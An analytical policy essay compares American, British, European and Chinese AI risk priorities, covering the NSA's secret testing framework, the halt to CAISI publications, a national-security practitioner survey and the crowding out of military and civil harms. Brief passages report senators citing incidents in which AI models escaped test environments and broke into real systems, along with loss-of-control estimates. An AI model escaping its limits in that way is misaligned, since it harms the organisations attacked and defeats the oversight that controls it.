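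A White House official confirmed that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability.

The framework is still secret. On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson told reporters that officials would not "broadcast" documents merely because they were unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued*). At the end of October, the administration declined to produce the key documents,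 despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government's index lists 60 pages of withheld records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). These include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared. The earliest of these messages is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners for a covered model five weeks before they finished the framework. Officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. If the companies supplied those lists, officials were choosing from customers the companies had already picked.

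### Who checks the NSA

The NSA director sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess models for the government. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

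Goldman's account of independence supports the objection. The proposed assessors would probably notice errors in building or running the tests, but they would be less likely to challenge the choice to test only cyber, because several of them work mainly for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The NSA also uses these models. According to press reports summarised by mattsbiodefense, Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to help it use Mythos in cyber operations. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it benefits from seeing the best hacking models early, and the framework gives it early access to the models it designates. The director therefore has a reason to set the threshold for designation low. A low threshold may also be the cautious choice, so an outsider could not tell which motive was behind a large number of designations.

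### The halt to public assessments

Within days of the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, attributed this to people familiar with the matter. In May the White House had already made CAISI take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

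The halt appears to still be in force. The centre was still not publishing on 8 November, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials had tied the pause to carrying out the order. By November the framework had been complete for three months, although other work under the order may have continued.

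Developers did not want CAISI sidelined. OpenAI argued to officials that the centre should keep its powers, and publicly called for it to have more resources and duties. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Security officials took authority away from the office the companies preferred, which counts against the view that the state simply follows the companies. The companies' preference may have been partly self-interested, since AI analysts thought that national-security officials might judge models risky and slow their release.

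The halt also removed the best way to check the government's judgment. Anyone could read the DeepSeek evaluation, see which models CAISI had compared and dispute its choice of tests. If CAISI now assesses how much a new model helps with a biological weapon, foundation officers will not learn the result.

### The military as a customer

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It replaced Memorandum 25, which had directed tests of models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly and keeping it there.

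Agencies must give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay and buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence.

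This part almost certainly came from a dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was worried that a developer might withdraw a model, which is a different risk from the misuse by users that developers worry about in their scaling policies.

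The memorandum's aim of preventing theft is closer to the companies' own aims. It directs the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained in February 2026 that Chinese developers were copying their models this way. Officials may have worried about such copying independently, but they were also promising the industry help it wanted.

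The public text contains many instructions on testing, but none to test whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are to standardise test methods, and the government is to plan a test range for AI in national security. These tests are to show whether the government's own systems are reliable and controllable. Nguyen, a former NSA official, thought the larger change was that testing, which had gone through NIST under Biden, now moved into the security agencies.

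A classified annex was due by early September and could contain the weapons tests that the public text omits. But Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, and it still included biological and chemical testing in its public part. The omission is therefore some evidence of a change in what officials wanted to emphasise, but much weaker evidence that the security agencies have stopped testing for those dangers.

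### Screening orders for DNA

The administration has dealt with biological risk mostly in other documents. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on biosecurity, and one of its main measures is synthesis screening, which does not involve testing AI. In this screening, a company that makes DNA to order for laboratories checks whether an order matches the genetic material of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Even if a chatbot made it easier to plan a biological attack, the attacker might still have to get past this check.

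Under the plan, any institution that receives federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen orders, and the government would enforce the rule instead of relying on the institutions' word. The White House science office would also help suppliers share data, so they could spot a customer who split a suspicious order among several of them.

Hopkins wrote for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and described the first of these measures and a requirement that CAISI give priority to biosecurity as two of the centre's main recommendations for the plan. This very close match between a grantee's advice and a government's policy supports the sceptic's case, though advisers have a reason to claim credit and other groups may have made the same proposals.

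But the idea of screening predates Open Philanthropy's decision to make biosecurity a priority in 2015. An industry group began to set common screening standards in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Biden's 2023 order tied screening to federal research money, and Trump renewed that condition in May 2025. People in the philanthropic network have pressed the government to make the rule stricter.

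Officials were due to publish a revised screening framework in early August 2025. By June 2026, according to mattsbiodefense, the Biden framework was gone, nothing had replaced it and screening was voluntary. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI wrote to Congress asking it to make screening compulsory. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. Open Philanthropy has helped to fund the Institute for Progress.

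The delay suggests that biological risk mattered less to the administration in practice than in its plans. Officials who thought AI was about to make bioweapons much easier to build would presumably have hurried to replace a safeguard they had removed. They may also have been short of staff or unable to agree on the details. Neither explanation suggests that they had looked at the evidence and found the danger small.

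### Britain's work on crime and control

The British government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The institute runs its criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

Only a state can make it legal to test whether a model can produce sexual images of children, because making such an image is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 ministers proposed a change in the law that would let them authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. The main scaling policies don't include child abuse images among the catastrophes they cover. British ministers had a reason to act that didn't depend on effective altruists, because they answer to voters who regard making these images as one of the worst uses of AI.

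UK AISI also kept working on loss of control, which the US Commerce Department would soon drop from CAISI's mandate. In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them under control. The fund started with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects. Even the original sum, about $20 million, was twice CAISI's yearly allocation, although it included private money and would pay for more than one year's work.

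The fund's private partners make it harder to treat the fund as a separate government judgment. They included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. Officials may well have chosen the subject before looking for partners. Still, a foundation officer who already funds alignment research may see the fund as a second opinion, even though some of the developers whose warnings she has read are also paying for it.

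Britain and the United States share more intelligence than almost any other pair of countries, and their AI safety institutes jointly tested the same models in 2024. If secret evidence had settled whether loss of control was a serious danger, both governments would probably have known about it. Their different choices in 2025 are easier to explain by politics and each government's advisers.

### Whether Mythos set the agenda

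A sceptic could answer that the US government took its new focus on cyber from an AI developer. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had discovered software flaws. By early May, officials were considering a compulsory review of new models, and reports named Mythos as the catalyst (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Trump signed the order about eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Without Mythos, there would probably have been no order in June.

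This point is strong on timing but weaker on whether officials used their own judgment. The Commerce Department had listed cybersecurity first among its demonstrable risks a year earlier, and the Pentagon had been building automated hacking systems since 2016. The intelligence agencies also tested Mythos themselves, so officials didn't have to take Anthropic's word. An official who hears of a danger from a company and then checks it is like Barnett's student who copies an answer and then checks it for mistakes.

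Officials did not adopt Anthropic's list either. The order sets a threshold only for cyber misuse, which has no separate threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. Officials seem to have accepted the company's evidence about one model but not its ranking of the dangers. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than a comparison of the documents would suggest.

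If the NSA director declined to designate a model that its developer had called dangerous, or designated one that its developer had called safe, that would show the state was making its own judgments. The designations are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

### Interests and judgments about risk

Most of the state's extra priorities come from its own interests rather than from a disagreement with foundations about the facts. A foundation officer could accept everything in the DeepSeek evaluation, agree that the Pentagon needs reliable suppliers, and still put bioweapons first.

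Executive Order 14409 provides for testing for cyber threats but not biological or chemical ones. The omission of biology looks more like a real disagreement, but it has simpler explanations. The order followed a scare about hacking, and the NSA, which makes the decisions under it, specialises in communications and computer networks. The administration had included biology in its Action Plan and never took it out of CAISI's mandate. If officials had left biology out because they thought a chatbot gave amateurs little help with a pathogen, the omission would be among the strongest independent evidence available.

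In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for federal testing to cover a broader list of risks: biological and chemical threats, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that break out of their test environments or otherwise ignore their limits. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), the senators based their case on incidents in which models had escaped and broken into the systems of real companies and governments.

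Here a factual judgment did change with the evidence. Loss of control had dropped out of CAISI's mandate in 2025, when it was mostly a prediction by researchers and philanthropists. The senators wanted it tested because it had begun to happen. But much of what they knew about it came from OpenAI's disclosures and from investigators OpenAI had invited.

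## What people outside both communities put first

Philanthropists, AI developers and officials have advised, funded and hired one another for years, so their agreement about bioweapons may reflect the danger or only their influence on one another. One test is to look at the priorities of people who did not help write their lists of threats, or who answer to different voters or rulers. If those people put the same threats first, and did not get their views from the same advisers, the agreement is more likely to reflect the danger.

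### A survey of practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. Few were outsiders to government, but they answered confidentially and as individuals, so none had to defend an official list of priorities.

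IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked people to suggest others. It offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Everyone answered the general sections, but the sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons were optional.

In one question, respondents were asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. The figures show how many put each threat in their top three.

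| Threat | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and manipulation of narratives | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The 72% is weaker support for the shared list than it looks, because the option combined several dangers. Someone worried only about Chinese hackers, or only about terrorists growing a virus, would have chosen it. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose those near the top.

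The optional sections separate the threats better. Of the 25 people who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would make biological research easier to misuse, but only 41% felt the same about chemistry. Seventy per cent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons or would do so within three years. Several added that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is much harder than designing one, which is consistent with the laboratory trial in which nearly all the novices failed. On cyber, 90% of those who answered rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a high or critical risk.

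People who choose to answer questions about a field usually work in it and may think it more important than others do, so these figures are a poor guide to how practitioners in general would rank biology against hacking. The gap between biology and chemistry is more useful because it comes from the same small group. Official lists usually group the two, but these respondents did not find them equally worrying.

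About half of the respondents also departed from the shared list by putting disinformation in their top three. Officials had left it out of the 2023 order's definition of a dangerous model, and OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The respondents may have had a different danger in mind from the one developers test for. Intelligence officers worry about forged reports reaching a president in a crisis, which could do great damage without changing any voter's mind.

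### The sample and its sponsor

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Ninety-three per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, said in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that IST had wanted people who deal with the technology. That choice makes sense for learning what informed practitioners think. But people who follow AI policy have usually read the developers' frameworks and the think-tank reports behind them, so surveying them is a weak test of whether those documents shaped their views.

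The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the survey and partnered with IST on the project. FLI campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It is separate from Open Philanthropy, and most of its money came from a cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. But Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.2 million in 2015, and the two have funded work on many of the same dangers. Two of the survey's four authors worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

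IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. FLI's support probably influenced the choice of questions more than the conclusions. The project set out to study loss of control, and respondents had to estimate its probability, predict when AI would match human intelligence and say how much risk of catastrophe society should accept. If a civil-rights group had sponsored the survey, respondents might instead have had to say how many wrongful arrests were acceptable.

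Respondents did not put loss of control first, which suggests that the sponsor did not also determine the answers. They still took it seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. The survey closed on 15 July, days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot explain these estimates.

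The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity made the results sound more alarming. Its web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, said that 33% of respondents expected loss of control, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), said that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. In the full report, that majority is 61% of the 56 people who answered both questions with a figure, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

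FLI also paid for *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of global risks. The conclusions of the two studies could still be sound and separately reached, but FLI helped decide that both subjects deserved a study.

### Military uses of commercial models

Some critics reject the shared list because of what it leaves out. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that the debate about AI and national security had focused on hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected what armed forces were already doing with AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

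Their subject is the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They say that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza, contributed to many civilian deaths through unreliable use of personal data. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. But military contractors were already offering to build such models into targeting and intelligence work.

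Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial AI models create two security risks. Companies train the models on huge amounts of personal information, and an adversary might extract that information or use the models to find people to attack. Armed forces that build these models into their systems also give enemies new ways to attack those systems, for example by corrupting the training data. The usual safeguards address neither risk. For instance, a model too small to reach the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order could still help select targets. Khlaaf and colleagues propose removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

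They make a stronger case that military use is missing from the list than that CBRN weapons should be taken off it. A hypothetical danger can still deserve precautions, and they do not estimate how likely a biological attack is. Their evidence that foundation models had caused deaths in war was also thin in 2024. But the omission of military use has become more important since then, because Trump ordered the armed forces in a June 2026 memorandum to adopt the most advanced commercial models without delay.

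IST's respondents, about 40% of whom had worked for the Defense Department, shared some of this concern. On military uses of AI, 62% put decisions moving too fast for human commanders among their top three worries. Fifty-six per cent would forbid lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52% would forbid AI in mass surveillance. They have little in common politically with AI Now, so their agreement is better evidence than another AI Now paper would be.

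Governments and developers might also both leave military use off a list of dangers simply because governments are the customers and developers want to sell to them. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the danger is small.

Khlaaf and Myers West went further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), arguing that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations had taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions, and had replaced established safety engineering with vaguer methods. This resembles the sceptic's account of how the list reached government, but the sceptic's complaint is that official agreement adds no evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the borrowed standards are too weak for military systems, where mistakes kill people.

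### Harms that have already happened

Other critics put harms in civilian life first. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that existential fears were "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that they would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Scientific American published a similar argument. Its examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* adds that companies repeatedly deploy AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse.

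Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. It dealt with unsafe systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations for automated decisions and access to a human alternative. One part of the US government had therefore produced a very different list of concerns a year before the executive order. When the government later gave prominence to catastrophic misuse, it was choosing between official views as well as adding to them.

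Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress has little patience for technology, so "we get one shot" at a law before it loses interest. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Both can be right, since a research institute can publish many papers while a Senate committee has time for only one bill. The 2023 order supports RAND's point because it covered both discrimination and weapons. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work supports Venkatasubramanian's, although ministers might have done this even if they had paid no attention to bioweapons.

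The critics have better evidence for the harms they emphasize. Courts and journalists have documented wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, but there is no documented case of a chatbot helping to start an epidemic. Raji and Venkatasubramanian, however, were objecting mainly to forecasts that machines will destroy humanity. Their objection is weaker against cyber misuse, which is on the list of catastrophic risks but was already a present harm by late 2025, when criminals and spies had used commercial models in real attacks.

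### The case for a short list

Developers reply that their scaling policies are meant only for the worst outcomes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control because these could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes", and leaves other problems to other policies. Google sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

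The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of specialists shows why a threat's severity can outweigh its rarity. The typical specialist expected highly capable AI to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points. That amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, even if no such epidemic occurs in most years. There is no record of past cases to check this estimate against, and if the specialists overestimated the increase tenfold, the minimum would be 120.

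A short list also has practical advantages. A company can test before release whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice, but it cannot easily test whether a landlord will use the model to reject tenants unfairly, because that depends on the landlord, the data and local law. A housing regulator is better placed to deal with unfair rejections.

This reply is reasonable for many everyday harms but does not explain why military use is missing. A false warning that led to a nuclear war would be at least as severe as any epidemic on the developers' lists. Of the 42 people who answered IST's nuclear questions, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI among their top three nuclear risks, and in their comments they worried more about an accident than a deliberate attack. In the full survey, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The main scaling policies have no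 threshold for this kind of accident, probably because they cover what a model can do in the wrong hands, whereas the accident would happen because the authorised owner trusted the model too much.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act grew out of laws on product safety and fundamental rights, and it does not apply to systems used only for military or national-security purposes. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

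Three of the four match the American lists of 2023, and the texts show how the ideas spread. In October 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct that described weapons, hacking and self-copying models in very similar language to the White House's July commitments. European legislators included the same dangers, again in similar words, in the AI Act of 2024. They acknowledged that the list came from elsewhere, introducing the dangers as ones that "international approaches have so far identified".

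The code's drafters also had links to the same circle. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand other participants could comment. The experts included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, lead author of the paper that the American order closely resembles, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found UK AISI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of human extinction, led the group on technical safeguards. But the experts also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent critic of technology companies' power.

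The code's first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The final code dropped it from the dangers that every signatory must assess. That change fits the critics' fear that attention to catastrophe crowds out other concerns, although Europe has separate laws against discrimination and the AI Act regulates AI in hiring and policing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes too far in claiming that political energy in Britain, Europe and elsewhere focuses on speculative future systems, since most of the Act deals with ordinary products.

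### The Chinese framework

China is a harder test because its government has no wish to please American foundations. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed.

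The framework covers nearly thirty risks. It warns that extremists and terrorists could learn about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems that retrieve documents, and recommends keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. It also calls for "circuit breakers" to stop a system that escapes control. According to China Daily (2025), a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the framework's aims included humanity's long-term survival.

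The framework is not binding, and it could be partly diplomacy, since it came with an official English translation. Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly for domestic use. The regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meeting a week later, and the previous version had already led to technical standards. If they are right, the list probably reflects what Chinese officials and their advisers believe.

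They may not have reached that belief independently. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the weapons threat was already in version 1.0. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) warns that AI could help non-experts design, synthesise, acquire and use such weapons. The American order of October 2023 uses the same four verbs in the same sequence, also about non-experts, and the Chinese drafters very probably knew its wording. Chinese and Western scientists were also in contact. In March 2024, Bengio and other Western researchers signed a statement in Beijing with Chinese colleagues, calling for limits on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that the drafters relied on that statement.

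The Chinese list has missiles where the American one has radiological weapons, which matches the categories in China's own export controls. Version 2.0 also describes a specific route by which terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge, so its drafters did more than repeat the earlier sentence. The most important difference is that the Communist Party's main concern remains politically sensitive content, which is the subject of most of China's binding AI rules. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also lists job losses, energy use and damage to education as concerns.

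| Danger | IST's respondents | European code | Chinese framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biological weapons are an example in the top-ranked option; chemistry worries specialists less | Named | Named, with nuclear weapons and missiles |
| Cyber misuse | An example in the top-ranked option | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | 39% rank gradual loss of human agency in their top three | Named | Named |
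| Manipulation and disinformation | 51% rank it in their top three | Named | The leading concern, mostly as control of political content |
| Discrimination | Not among the top four | In the first draft; not among the final four | Named |

### Real threats and missing threats

The conclusion that the listed threats are real is easy to confuse with the conclusion that the list leaves out nothing important.

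Wide agreement gives some support to the first. American practitioners, European regulators and Chinese officials could all have rejected biological and cyber threats, and none did. But their judgments are not fully independent, because the European and Chinese texts both show signs of American wording and IST's respondents work in the same policy world. This lack of independence hardly matters for cyber misuse, since anyone can examine the attacks, but it matters a great deal for bioweapons, where much of the agreement goes back to a few texts from 2023 and the experiments are still inconclusive.

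Agreement is much less useful for the second conclusion, and a method from ecology shows why. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks one catch, releases it, and counts the marked fish in a second catch. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by that count. A large overlap suggests that few fish went uncaught.

Suppose two bodies each name six dangers, and five appear on both lists. If they searched separately, the estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ 5, or about seven. They have named seven between them, so the combined list looks almost complete. But the same lists could arise if the second body copied four dangers from the first and found only two itself, one of which the first had also named. The estimate would then be 6 × 2 ÷ 1, or twelve, with five dangers missing. Numbers this small give only a rough estimate, and the method assumes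 that every danger is equally easy to notice. Slow or unfamiliar dangers are harder for everyone to notice, so the true number missing could be higher still.

Manipulation is the clearest candidate for a threat missing from the American list. IST's respondents, the European drafters and the Chinese government all gave it prominence, though for different reasons, and China's is partly censorship. Military use is another candidate, supported by AI Now and by people who have worked at the Pentagon. Besides offering a fixed set of answers, IST's survey let people write their own, which could reveal dangers its designers hadn't thought of. One respondent suggested that the decisive contest with China might be over whose models become the basic infrastructure of other countries' governments and armies.
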